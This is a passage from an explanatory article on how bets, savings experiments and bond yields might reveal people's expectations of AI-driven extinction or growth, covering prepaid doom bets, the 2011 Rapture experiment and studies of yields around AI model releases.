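A debtor can also go bankrupt. Another commenter observed that someone who firmly expects the world to end will plan to have no money left by then, perhaps by giving it to a church or losing it in Las Vegas. Clara would win but have nothing to collect, so she would want extra interest to cover that risk. If she could earn 5% elsewhere and thought Elena had an 80% chance of being able to pay, she would need a promise of 2.04 ounces for each ounce she lent, even if she were sure that the world would survive. An observer who knew about the 5% but not about Elena's finances would infer from Clara's terms that she saw a 20% chance of apocalypse.

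Collateral is the usual protection against bankruptcy, but here it would defeat the purpose of the bet. If Elena has to deposit two ounces for every ounce she receives, she has one ounce less to spend before the end than if she had never bet.

Gold might also keep its value, and one reader thought it could become extremely valuable after a Singularity. Suppose lenders can still enforce debts after the event, and let k be the value of an ounce to Elena then, compared with an ounce now. In the break-even equation, s becomes s + (1 − s)k. At a discount rate of 3% and with k at one half, Elena breaks even at a survival chance of 34%, down from 67%. If gold tripled in value, she could never expect to gain, however sure she was that the event was coming. Another reader expected asteroid mining to flood the market with gold, perhaps in the 2020s, which would make Elena's debt easy to repay even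 without an apocalypse.

Elena's date has now passed. Gold traded at about $3,720 an ounce on 4 December 2026 (Hoffman, 2026, *Gold price trades near $3,720/oz after preliminary Consumer Sentiment rises to 55.7*). If Elena had signed in 2010 and paid at the start of each year, she would have returned fourteen ounces by now and would still owe six, worth about $22,300. The dollar value of her debt changes for reasons unrelated to her forecast. Two days earlier, for example, gold had risen by $54 in a day amid weak hiring figures and tension in the Strait of Hormuz, according to Kitco News.

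### Yudkowsky's reply and concession

Yudkowsky did not dispute that the market should in theory recover interest rates, but he asked whether it might still be interesting to see if traders who were thinking about the Singularity arrived at a different rate. He also saw the market as a way for people to back their stated beliefs with money. He wouldn't have felt comfortable taking out an ordinary loan due in 2080 because he expected never to repay it, but a lender who accepted the bet would know what he expected. A commenter saw nothing wrong with the ordinary loan, since a bank that privately expected falling prices wouldn't warn its mortgage customers either.

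Hanson answered that heavily traded markets already revealed short-term interest rates. He would have liked markets to reveal very long-term rates too, the kind that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish later used to draw conclusions about AI. But he thought it would be hard to get traders to think about any particular topic, because they would think about whatever seemed most relevant to the price. A trader who knew nothing about AI but could predict central banks' decisions might well make more money than an AI expert.

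Yudkowsky eventually agreed. In a comment to his past self he wrote, "Robin is just right here, your idea doesn't work", and he added a note to the post saying that Hanson had shown why. But he kept the idea of paying the pessimist first. Caplan (2017) reports that Yudkowsky accepted $100 and promised to pay $200, adjusted for inflation, if hostile or careless AI has not ended the world by 2030.

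### Separating impatience from fear

Analysts can separate the chance of payment from the interest rate when a financial market prices both a risky promise and a safer one. Some life annuities guarantee the first few years of income, which goes to a beneficiary if the buyer dies. Suppose a guaranteed dollar in ten years costs 61 cents, and a dollar payable only if the buyer is alive costs 49 cents. Both prices reflect the same interest rate, so dividing 49 by 61 gives an 80% chance of survival. Milevsky and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this comparison, fitting interest rates and death rates jointly to the average quotes for seven ages and six guarantee periods.

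Lenders to companies do something similar. *A Guide to Modeling Credit Term Structures* (Berd, 2009) describes the conventional method, which treats the discount on a company's bond as the discount on a safe government bond multiplied by an extra discount for the company's own risk. Berd argues that this method fails for companies close to default, but it is a usable shortcut for healthy ones. Investors can't use it to measure the risk of an apocalypse, because both bonds would become worthless together. That risk is already part of the discount on the government bond, so it cancels out when they compare the two. To measure it, they would need a promise of payment that somebody could still collect and benefit from after the apocalypse.

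Following Yudkowsky's suggestion to look for a different rate, one could also compare two groups of equally impatient people. Suppose AI researchers lend only to one another, and civil engineers do the same. For a ten-year loan, the researchers settle on a repayment of 2 ounces per ounce and the engineers on 1.6. In each group the repayment equals (1 + r)¹⁰ / s, and if r is the same in both, it cancels. The researchers' survival chance is then 1.6 / 2, or 80%, of the engineers'. If the engineers put survival at 99%, the researchers put it at 79%. If the engineers put it at 90%, the researchers put it at 72%. The comparison measures how far apart the groups are, but not which pair of estimates is right.

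The two groups would have to be similar in age, wealth and concern for their children. They also couldn't be allowed to borrow from each other, because researchers would take the engineers' cheaper loans until the difference disappeared. Even a small mismatch in impatience matters. If the researchers discount the future by one percentage point a year more than the engineers, the true ratio is about 88% instead of 80%. Organisers could look for such a mismatch by having both groups trade one-month loans, over which the risk of an apocalypse is negligible. However, Growiec and Prettner note that people probably discount hyperbolically, steeply at first and less steeply later, so two groups that match over a month may not match over ten years.

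Tracking the groups over time would remove more of the problem, because a rise in interest rates would affect both groups and a stable difference in impatience would lower the ratio by the same proportion every year. If the measured ratio fell from 80% to 72% after an alarming result in AI, the researchers' estimate of survival would have dropped by a tenth relative to the engineers', even if neither estimate was known.

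## Bets in which the optimist pays first

In a *prepaid bet*, the person who expects humanity to survive pays now, and the person who expects the end repays the money with interest if the world still exists on an agreed date. The economist Garett Jones, writing for Econlib (2012), called this an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. He suggested that someone who expected a collapse within twelve years could take $1 now and promise to return $2, or perhaps $4 if they had no collateral. These promises amount to annual interest of 5.9% and 12.2%. The chance of a collapse is the same in both, so the higher rate compensates the optimist for the risk that the pessimist will break the promise.

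### Three bets on AI

In the 2017 bet, Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky promised to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. Caplan also wins if a person deliberately uses an AI to end the world, although he could not collect in that case. Yudkowsky's heir owes the debt only if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

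*I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) describes a much larger bet. Vasco Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Greg Colbourn, who supports the group, promised to transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year. He wanted the profit to go to animal charities.

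In 2026 Colbourn also took $250 from Caplan, on the terms that Yudkowsky had accepted nine years earlier.

| Bet | Owed if humanity survives | Yearly real return | Break-even chance of doom at a discount rate of 0% | at 2% | at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, $100 in 2017 | $200 in January 2030 | 5.5% | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, €10,000 in 2024 | €20,000 in January 2028 | 21% | 50% | 46% | 40% |
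| Caplan and Colbourn, $250 in 2026 | $500 in January 2030 | at least 19% | 50% | 46% | about 40% |

The last three columns use the break-even formula from the 2007 gold contract. In each bet, the pessimist repays double the optimist's payment if the world survives, so a pessimist who doesn't mind waiting gains on average if the chance of doom is above 50%. But over the thirteen years of Caplan's bet, ordinary impatience can account for nearly the whole premium. Caplan described it as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. Colbourn's bets are shorter, so impatience explains less of their premiums.

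A commenter on Caplan's post, entirelyuseless, reports a bet with a different condition. Yudkowsky took $10 in 2008 and will owe $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that doesn't share human aims and the world survives it. Leaving interest aside, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1%. He could think that because he believes such an AI would kill everyone, or because he believes nobody will build one.

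### A price that two people agreed on

Grilo published his reasoning. Global stocks have returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900, so his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 by January 2028 if he had invested it in them instead. To match that, he needed to receive 60% of the promised €20,000 on average, and he expected to receive 90%. Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay. If he valued money now and later equally, €20,000 was the most he could promise without expecting a loss.

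Allowing for Grilo's 10% risk of not being paid, any sum between about €13,300 and €20,000 would have suited both men, and they settled at the top of that range. On an exchange, other optimists would have offered Colbourn better terms. Several readers did volunteer to take Grilo's side once the bet was public, one of them for a six-figure sum. The 21% return therefore depends partly on which two people negotiated the bet.

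Extinction risk had almost no influence on the lowest sum that Grilo would accept. A risk of one in ten million a year reduces the value of €20,000 by less than a cent, while a 10% risk of default reduces it by €2,000. His terms are therefore better evidence of how much he trusted Colbourn to pay than of how likely he thought extinction was.

### Why not borrow from a bank?

The economist Scott Sumner asked in a comment on Caplan's 2017 post how the bet differed from any other loan. Readers of Grilo's post developed this question into two objections.

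One problem is collateral, which also caused trouble for the 2007 proposal. If Colbourn has to set aside €20,000 to be sure that he can pay, he would do better to donate €10,000 of his own. In the discussion of Grilo's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that a bet on doom can't be good for the pessimist unless they plan to spend everything before the debt falls due, or expect very high returns on their investments. He wrote that what matters to someone who expects the end is how much they spend in the time left, though people tend to look at how much they hold.

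The objection is weaker if the reserve is useful in the meantime. In a comment on Jones's article, gwern had pointed out that someone who mortgages a house gets the money and can still live there. A pessimist can also plan to repay from future wages, which are of no use before they arrive. But then the optimist depends on the pessimist staying employed and willing to pay.

The other objection is that loans cost less. Stein-Perlman said that Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000 for PauseAI and repaid about €15,000 after four years. Colbourn answered that banks would not lend to him. He had assets, but his only income was a small and irregular amount of rent, and he had already failed to get a mortgage. He could borrow against his cryptocurrency at about 10%, though the rate might rise above 15% and he might lose the collateral.

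Even those loans look cheaper than the bet. Over the same period, a €10,000 debt would grow to about €14,200 at 10% or €16,700 at 15%, compared with the €20,000 plus inflation owed on the bet. Fear of doom can't explain why Colbourn chose the bet, because doom would cancel a loan too. He must have had another reason to accept paying at least €3,300 more if humanity survived.

Colbourn was partly attracted by the lack of collateral, but he called signalling his major motivation. He wanted to show how serious he was, and thought a smaller sum would have little effect because Caplan and Yudkowsky already had a bet. He was willing to bet up to $250,000. He would also have preferred an opponent who wanted AI to advance faster, because a bet with someone who already took the danger seriously made a weaker statement. One critic in the discussion disliked money-losing bets that serve as publicity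 but look like forecasts, and another thought such bets made it harder to infer people's beliefs from their bets.

Colbourn denied that he expected to lose. He thought PauseAI could do much more with $10,000 in 2024 than with $19,000 at the end of 2027. If that comparison assumes humanity survives, it is nearly enough to justify the bet even with no chance of doom. If it already includes a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to use the later money, the $19,000 is worth only $9,500 in expectation, and fear of doom explains most of the preference. Colbourn also expected his investments to more than double by the repayment date if humanity survived. The bet let him fund PauseAI without selling any of them, so with that return he would have expected to gain even if he had thought AI harmless.

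Yudkowsky joked that he was exploiting Caplan's talent for winning bets by giving him a stake in the world's survival. Caplan had a perfect record, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the US presidential election. Yudkowsky added that his bet with Caplan did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030.

### Whether the pessimist will pay

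Jones wrote that the obstacle for a pessimist is "your own trustworthiness". Commenters in *Betting on bad futures*, a 2012 discussion of his article, worried about unpaid debts, as readers of the 2007 proposal had. Ted Sanders, commenting on Caplan's 2017 bet, thought its value depended most on whether both sides would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle.

Colbourn denied that he might spend everything and default. He said that only a sociopath with no concern for public disgrace would do so, and that he valued his reputation more than the sums involved. Grilo found it reassuring that Colbourn had altruistic reasons for betting. Strangers wanted more security, which Colbourn struggled to provide. Someone who had consulted a lawyer told him that a court would probably not enforce a contract secured on his house. Escrow would tie up his funds and require both sides to trust whoever held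 the money. Cryptocurrency contracts would tie up even more, because the collateral has to cover the debt even after its price crashes.

One attempted solution was to call the arrangement a gift instead of a bet. *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers* (bruce, 2025) describes a deal in which bruce, a forum user, gave $5,000 to PauseAI US, and Colbourn promised gifts of $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028, adjusted for inflation. Colbourn owes each gift only if more than a billion people are alive on its date. The return is again about 21% a year, although bruce warns that a court might not enforce the deed. The threshold also changes which catastrophes would cancel the debt. A plague that killed nine-tenths of humanity would release Colbourn from these gifts, but not from his debt to Grilo if Grilo or an heir survived.

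### What accepting or refusing the terms reveals

Taking the optimist's money shows that the pessimist values it more than the promised repayment, but not why. *You can't really bet on doom* calls this a weak signal, because some people value the present far above the future and others are bad at saving. The sums can also be too small to matter. Another of Caplan's commenters noted that $100 over thirteen years is trivial next to a person's income.

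Refusing to bet is also hard to interpret. Caplan reports that only Yudkowsky had tried to make his bet before Colbourn did. But a pessimist who can get a cheaper bank loan should turn Caplan down, however frightened they are. Caplan replies that he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the last years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously.

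The surer they are of doom, the more they should borrow. Suppose Elena expects to earn $50,000 before a certain date and $50,000 in an equally long period after it, and can borrow without interest. With the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz gave their traders, she should borrow nothing if she is sure she will survive. If she puts the chance of doom at 50%, she should borrow about $17,000, because if she is wrong she will have to live on what is left after repaying the loan. At 90% she should borrow about $41,000. Caplan's argument therefore has force against people who are nearly certain of an early end, but much less against those who think it as likely as not. It also holds only if they want to spend the money on themselves and can find a lender.

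There is some evidence that fear of nuclear war changes saving without any formal bet. In *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings*, Russett and Slemrod used American telephone surveys from April and October 1990 and found that people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving, even after allowing for demographic, economic and psychological differences. *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving* compared twenty OECD countries between 1981 and 1984. A 10% increase in the share of people who thought a world war was likely was associated with a private saving rate 4.1 percentage points lower. With only twenty countries, other differences between them could easily account for part of so large an effect.

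We can infer slightly more about the optimist from the terms. Grilo must have put the chance that humanity survives *and* Colbourn pays at 60% or more. Grilo therefore cannot have shared Colbourn's forecast, but could have put the risk of extinction at, for example, 1% or 20%.

### An experiment before the predicted end

In 2011 four economists made the same kind of offer without lending anybody money. Harold Camping, the president of the Christian network Family Radio, had announced that the Rapture would occur on 21 May. He said God would take the saved to heaven that day and leave everyone else to five months of horror before destroying the world on 21 October. If he was right, money would be useless to everyone after 21 May. The economists offered his followers a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum four weeks later, when the date would have passed (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues,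 2012, *The Economics of Faith*).

A believer who takes the $5 gives up the later money instead of promising to repay it. The researchers therefore didn't have to worry about default, and participants had no reason to put money aside. The drawback is that somebody has to fund the larger sum, which would be expensive for sums as large as Colbourn's.

The researchers recruited 23 usable participants outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, California, on 8 and 15 May. For comparison, they recruited 29 Seventh-day Adventists at a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ's return and a day of judgment but hold that nobody can know the date.

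Each participant saw a picture of fifty balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball from a bag. A participant who had circled that amount got a cheque for it, dated four weeks ahead, and anyone else got a $5 cheque dated that day. Circling fewer balls could not make the later payments larger, so participants did best by answering honestly.

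The smallest amount each person circled is the least they would accept for waiting. The median was $7 for the Adventists. One Family Radio member required $200, and the rest refused even $500, the highest amount offered.

To turn these answers into a probability, the researchers assumed that both groups were equally impatient. An Adventist who wants $7 instead of $5 values a dollar in four weeks at 5/7, or about 71 cents. If p is the chance that the world carries on, a Family Radio member who wants $500 has

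5 = 0.71 × p × 500

which makes p about 1.4%, and the chance of the Rapture 98.6%. This is a minimum, because people who refused $500 might have refused far more.

Without the Adventist comparison, the same calculation would give 99%, so the correction hardly matters for people who are virtually certain, but it would matter a great deal for milder beliefs. A person who asked for $14 would seem to expect the end with a probability of 64%, but allowing for impatience would lower that to 50%. Without the correction, the Adventists themselves would seem to see a 29% chance of the world ending within four weeks. Their answers also make it unlikely that Camping's followers misunderstood the task or distrusted the cheques, since people with similar beliefs were willing to wait for $2 more.

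The researchers also varied how much money a false belief would cost. For some participants the choice counted if one coin came up heads (a 50% chance), and for others only if four did (a 6% chance). Someone willing to wait for any amount above $5 could expect $79 if the choice counted, so holding out for the $5 cost about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. Family Radio members refused the later money in both. Their faith may not have depended on how much they stood to lose, but 23 people are too few to reveal a moderate effect, and an ethics board ruled out much larger sums. These members may also not have been typical followers. About half the people approached in the two congregations declined after reading the consent form, and some had religious objections to anything that resembled gambling or work on the Sabbath.

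The gap between the two groups is wide enough that even this small sample is convincing evidence that the followers were sincere, though not that Camping was right. The world did not end, and followers on an online forum proposed a series of new deadlines, starting with midnight in Jerusalem and then an hour later to allow for daylight saving time. Two days after the failed date, Camping announced that a spiritual judgment had taken place. A market made up of his followers, all trading honestly, would have put the probability of the world ending at about 99%.

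### Why four weeks were enough

The comparison worked because the two groups disagreed about a particular day. On average, the Adventists put the chance of Judgment Day in their own lifetimes at about 40%. Spread evenly over 35 years, that is only about 0.1% for any four weeks, too little to affect their answers. If the payments were 35 years away, however, the Adventists' answers would reflect most of that 40%, and subtracting them from the followers' answers would remove much of the fear the experiment was supposed to measure.

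The followers' certainty also made their belief easy to detect. If the Adventists had come to believe there was a 1% chance that the world would end within four weeks, their median demand would have risen from $7 to about $7.07, a change too small to see among 29 people whose average answer was around $20.

A fixed date would let researchers do without a comparison group by asking the same person to choose between payments on 20 May and 22 May. Almost nobody is impatient enough to care about two days, so any large difference in how the person valued the two payments would come from the prophecy. AI risk has no fixed date. At the 0.08% a year implied by the specialists in the 2022 tournament, one extra day's wait reduces the value of a $500 payment by about a tenth of a cent. The danger becomes large enough to measure only over decades, when the effects of impatience and the risk of default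 have grown too.

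## What bond prices say about the end of the world

Anyone who buys a thirty-year government bond is making a prepaid bet that the world, the government and its currency will last. Default is less of a worry than with a private bettor, and the market is vast, with private investors holding about $17 trillion of US government debt at the start of 2023. Hanson objected in 2007 that Yudkowsky's apocalypse market would only reveal interest rates. In January 2023, Chow and colleagues asked what they could learn about AI from existing interest rates.

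They looked mainly at inflation-linked bonds, which the US Treasury has issued since 1997. The Treasury raises the repayments in line with consumer prices, so their yield gives a real interest rate without anyone having to guess future inflation.

### How extinction gets into an interest rate

Suppose Clara can either spend a dollar now or lend it and spend 1 + r dollars next year. A dollar next year is worth less to her for three reasons. She is impatient, humanity may go extinct before she can spend it, and if she expects to be richer by then, an extra dollar will matter less. The symbol σ (sigma) measures the effect of being richer: when her consumption grows by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by σ%. Under logarithmic utility, σ is 1. Clara will lend only if the interest makes up for all three reasons, which for small numbers means

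r = ρ + σg

Here g is the expected growth of consumption, and ρ (rho) is impatience plus the hazard rate. At any lower rate, people like Clara would rather spend than lend, so borrowers would have to offer more. Economists call this the Ramsey rule. With σ at 1, it gives these rates:

| Expectation | Impatience | Hazard rate | Growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 1% | 0% | 2% | 3% |
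| Risk of extinction | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Faster growth | 1% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Some of each | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Risk of extinction and no growth | 1% | 2% | 0% | 3% |

Anyone who knows what people expect about growth and extinction can calculate the real interest rate, but can't infer those expectations from the rate alone, because different expectations can produce the same rate. A real rate of 5% could reflect a 2% annual hazard rate, which means a 45% chance of extinction within thirty years, or two extra points of annual growth, which would make the economy about 80% larger after thirty years than it would otherwise have been. Even an ordinary rate of 3% doesn't prove that lenders feel safe, because they may fear extinction but also expect the economy to stagnate, which would offset the effect of that fear on the rate.

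No one knows σ either. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) reports that economists usually choose values equivalent to a σ between 0.5 and 5. An extra percentage point of growth could therefore raise the interest rate by between 0.5 and 5 percentage points.

Disasters that leave survivors can lower the rate instead. Suppose there is a 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe that halves everyone's consumption, but the government keeps paying its debts. With σ at 1, a dollar is worth twice as much after the catastrophe, so k is 2. Clara now values the bond as insurance, and the rate she will accept falls from about 3% to about 1%. If she also sees a 2% yearly chance of extinction, the two effects cancel and the rate returns to about 3%.

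### The argument from low yields

Chow and colleagues put forecasts of *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, into a version of this rule that allows for uncertainty. They took their dates from the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who estimated about a 45% chance of such AI by 2043. They assumed a 15% chance that it would kill everyone when it came, and an 85% chance that it would raise economic growth from 1.8% to 30% a year.

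With these forecasts, the model produced a thirty-year real interest rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if transformative AI never arrived. The actual yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Because the model's rate was too high even without AI, the difference between its two rates is more useful than either rate alone. Cotra's forecast should have raised the rate by about three points. Shorter timelines added more, with 6.5 points for a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2032 and 13 points for a 50% chance by 2027.

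When Chow and colleagues raised the chance of extinction from 0% to 100%, the interest rate rose only from 5.8% to 6.3%. After twenty years of 30% growth, people would be 190 times richer, and with σ at 1 an extra dollar would be worth about half a cent to them in today's terms. They would then have almost as little reason to hold a bond as if they expected extinction. The bond market is therefore a market on the generic apocalypse, as Yudkowsky's would have been, and barely distinguishes extinction from very rapid growth.

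Chow and colleagues offered two readings of the low yields. One is that investors are well informed and don't expect transformative AI, good or bad, within the next thirty to fifty years. They were most confident about the first ten years, saying they thought the market was "decisively rejecting" transformative AI in that period. The other is that investors are wrong, in which case anyone who knows better can borrow at low rates or bet that rates will rise. A rise of three percentage points would cut the value of Treasury bonds with more than ten years to run by roughly $1 trillion, and people who had bet against those bonds would gain. Chow and colleagues admit that the bet fails if AI kills everyone overnight, before other investors have had time to worry.

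They supported the first reading by showing that countries with higher real interest rates have tended to grow faster over the following ten to twenty years. Their paper adds survey forecasts from 89 countries, which also show higher real rates where people expect more growth. All this supports the growth half of the rule. They also searched the literature on existential risk and found essentially no direct evidence.

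### Yields since 2022

The June 2026 version of their paper still argues that either outcome would raise long-term rates, but those rates are now higher. In August 2026 the Treasury sold thirty-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for such a bond since 2001, according to TipsWatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). That is about 1.4 percentage points more than at the end of 2022.

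If AI caused the whole increase, the increase would fit a chance of transformative AI by 2043 of a little over 20% in the 2023 model. It would also fit an extra extinction risk of 1.4% a year, or 34% over thirty years. But TipsWatch attributes most of the rise during 2026 to an inflation shock. Halperin, interviewed in March for Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), thought monetary policy and the fight against inflation probably explained the rise since the pandemic. Technology companies were also borrowing heavily to build data centres, which raises interest rates whether or not lenders expect transformative AI. Halperin still saw yields far below what investors would demand if they shared the beliefs about AI of people in San Francisco.

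*Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) is the most careful attempt to trace the increase. Christensen and Rudebusch studied the *natural rate*, the short-term real interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Their four estimates of it, based on bond prices, had each risen by about a percentage point since 2020 or 2021. They then added up the changes in these estimates within a day of particular kinds of news. The estimates rose by about a fifth of the total within a day of 52 pieces of news about government budgets, but fell by between 0.23 and 0.35 points within a day of 26 AI model releases. Federal Reserve meetings didn't explain the increase either, and Christensen and Rudebusch call it a puzzle. Most of the increase had happened by the end of 2023, before most of those AI models were released.

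### Yields fall when new AI models come out

Christensen and Rudebusch took their AI dates from Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), which had already found the same surprising pattern. Andrews and Farboodi examined 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. On average, yields on some US government bonds fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point around a release and were still lower six weeks later. The decline usually began ten to fifteen trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models.

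Bond yields move for many reasons, so Andrews and Farboodi tested whether the pattern was a coincidence. In one test they measured how yields moved around randomly chosen dates, repeating the draw 5,000 times and keeping the number of releases in each year the same. After correction for the number of bonds examined, random dates gave a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time over a window of fifteen trading days on either side, and 13% of the time over thirty. A second test kept the release dates but shifted the record of yields by up to 199 trading days in either direction. The corresponding figures were 8% and 15%. The evidence from all 30 dates together is suggestive but not overwhelming.

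The evidence is stronger when combined with a crowd forecast. Metaculus has a long-running question on when the first general AI will arrive. The median date moved closer around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17. Random dates matched that fall 0.7% of the time over the shorter window and 4% over the longer one. A third test ranked the releases by how far the forecast date and yields moved. Over the shorter window, yields tended to fall further when the date moved closer by more, with a rank correlation of 0.61 for ten-year inflation-linked bonds. Over the longer window, the link was too weak to distinguish from chance.

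Leaving out any single release made little difference to the size of the fall, but leaving out some combinations of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. That matters because GPT-4, for example, was released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Bond investors probably do respond to AI news, but according to the Ramsey rule, news that transformative AI is closer should make yields rise.

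### What the fall might mean

In their 2025 version, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, Andrews and Farboodi applied the rule literally. By that rule, if yields fell, investors must have lowered their expectations of growth, their estimate of the chance of an extreme outcome (extinction or a world so rich that money no longer matters), or both. Investors might, for example, have found the new models less dangerous than they had feared.

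This is hard to accept as the full explanation because the implied effects are so large. If the releases changed only the chance of an extreme outcome, the average release lowered its annual probability by 0.098 percentage points, and the 30 releases together lowered it by 2.93. Before the first release, that probability would have added almost three percentage points to long-term real yields, but the entire thirty-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. Andrews and Farboodi concede that their estimates may seem surprisingly large, and the 2026 version of their paper treats this reading as one of several.

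They also test whether extreme outcomes can be the only cause of the fall. The chance of such an outcome cancels out in a comparison of two government bonds that mature on the same day, as it does between a company's bond and the government's. If nothing else had changed around the releases, the ratio between the prices of an ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one would have stayed the same. It changed for bonds with nine or more years to run, so something else must have changed, possibly expectations of inflation. The test can't show how much of the fall, if any, came from a smaller fear of extinction.

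*Precautionary saving* is another possible explanation. People who are less sure of their future income save more, which lowers interest rates. The simplest version of the rule that includes uncertainty subtracts ½σ²V from the rate, where V is the variance of growth. If σ is 2 and people's uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of ten percentage points, the rate falls by two points, enough to offset the effect of a 2% annual hazard rate. Andrews and Farboodi looked for this effect by comparing maturities. In their model, uncertainty about long-run growth builds up over time and should lower distant interest rates more than nearer ones. They found a similar fall at all the horizons they compared, from ten to twenty years ahead, and concluded that uncertainty played little part. That conclusion depends on a restrictive model, but it is evidence against the simplest precautionary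 explanation.

Other economists think the rule fails because it treats everyone as a single average person. In Caleb Maresca's model, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. The gains go mainly to people who own risky assets such as shares. People who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to become poorer, so they save more. Ricardo Caballero reaches a similar result by arguing that an AI boom enriches people who are already wealthy, and that they save a larger share of what they gain. On either account, lower yields would be compatible with faster growth and would not be evidence about extinction.

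The bonds may also have become safer. In The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron point out that when the economy grows faster, the US government collects a lot more tax and spends only a little more. Good news about AI would then make the government more likely to be able to pay its debts comfortably, and investors would accept a lower yield. If this were the main cause, the cost of insuring against a US default should fall around the releases, and company bonds should look riskier by comparison. Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of either.

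None of these accounts explains why yields didn't rise when Metaculus forecasters pushed back their expected dates for general AI. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the model releases at those times were mildly good news. On a different Metaculus question, about human-level AI by 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around those releases, compared with 1.3 points around the others. But that question was close to its ceiling by late 2023, so nearly all the difference comes from the earliest releases. Daniel Björkegren, who built on their work, found that yields fell around releases of proprietary models but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. Perhaps investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is.

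### Would people really stop saving?

The argument from low yields assumes that people who expect extinction save less. One objection is that they may still plan for survival, since their savings matter only if they survive. The rule already accounts for this. With a 2% hazard rate, Clara still lends but asks for 5% instead of 3%. The objection works only if people ignore the danger altogether when they decide how much to save.

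Chow and colleagues think the best evidence comes from people who learn something about their own life expectancy. When a new AIDS treatment reached parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies show that people respond to a risk of death when it is personal and a doctor has confirmed it, but they may not respond the same way to a disputed forecast about AI.

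The 2023 paper argues that interest rates could respond even if ordinary savers were oblivious, as long as investors saw what was coming. This is convincing for a boom, because an investor who foresees one can sell bonds now and profit when rates rise, but less so for extinction. If savers never become frightened, rates never rise, and the investor makes no profit before the end.

Bond prices also give more weight to the views of the rich. Chow and colleagues describe asset prices as roughly an average of investors' views weighted by wealth, like the price in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model. If people who own 1% of all wealth expect extinction at 10% a year and nobody else expects it at all, their view raises the interest rate by only about 0.1 percentage points. A single pessimist who borrows changes the rate even less.

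By this rule, the extinction forecast of 0.08% a year from specialists in the 2022 tournament would add 0.08 percentage points to yields, too little to distinguish from everything else that moves them. Shortly before the August 2026 auction, thirty-year yields briefly fell by 0.09 points and then partly recovered. Christensen and Rudebusch cite an estimate that long-term real rates rise by about a quarter of a point when the projected government deficit grows by 1% of national income. Ageing populations and foreign savings also affect yields. Low yields can be evidence against a large, widely shared expectation of doom, but they are consistent with every figure the tournament produced.

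Even beliefs about AI can affect bond prices in other ways. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), an earlier paper by Maresca, describes households competing to build up wealth before the technology arrives, which could push interest rates up long before any breakthrough. In another of Maresca's models, expecting AI lowers rates.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI led to a new product such as a treatment for ageing, even a very rich person might still have an excellent use for an extra dollar. Good AI would then have little effect on interest rates, while the threat of extinction would still raise them. This would make low yields stronger evidence against extinction than Chow and colleagues supposed, but weaker evidence against a boom.

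### Adding share prices

Shares look like a natural way to tell the two apart, since extinction would ruin shareholders and a boom might enrich them. But faster growth also raises the interest rate, which makes future profits worth less today. In a standard formula, a share whose dividends grow at a steady rate g is worth this year's dividend divided by the difference between the discount rate and g. Suppose the discount rate is the real interest rate plus three points for risk, with 1% impatience and 2% growth to begin with. Adding two points to the hazard rate or to growth then has these effects:

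| σ | Extra hazard: real yield | Extra hazard: share prices | Extra growth: real yield | Extra growth: share prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2 points | −40% | +1 point | +50% |
| 1 | +2 points | −33% | +2 points | no change |
| 2 | +2 points | −25% | +4 points | −25% |

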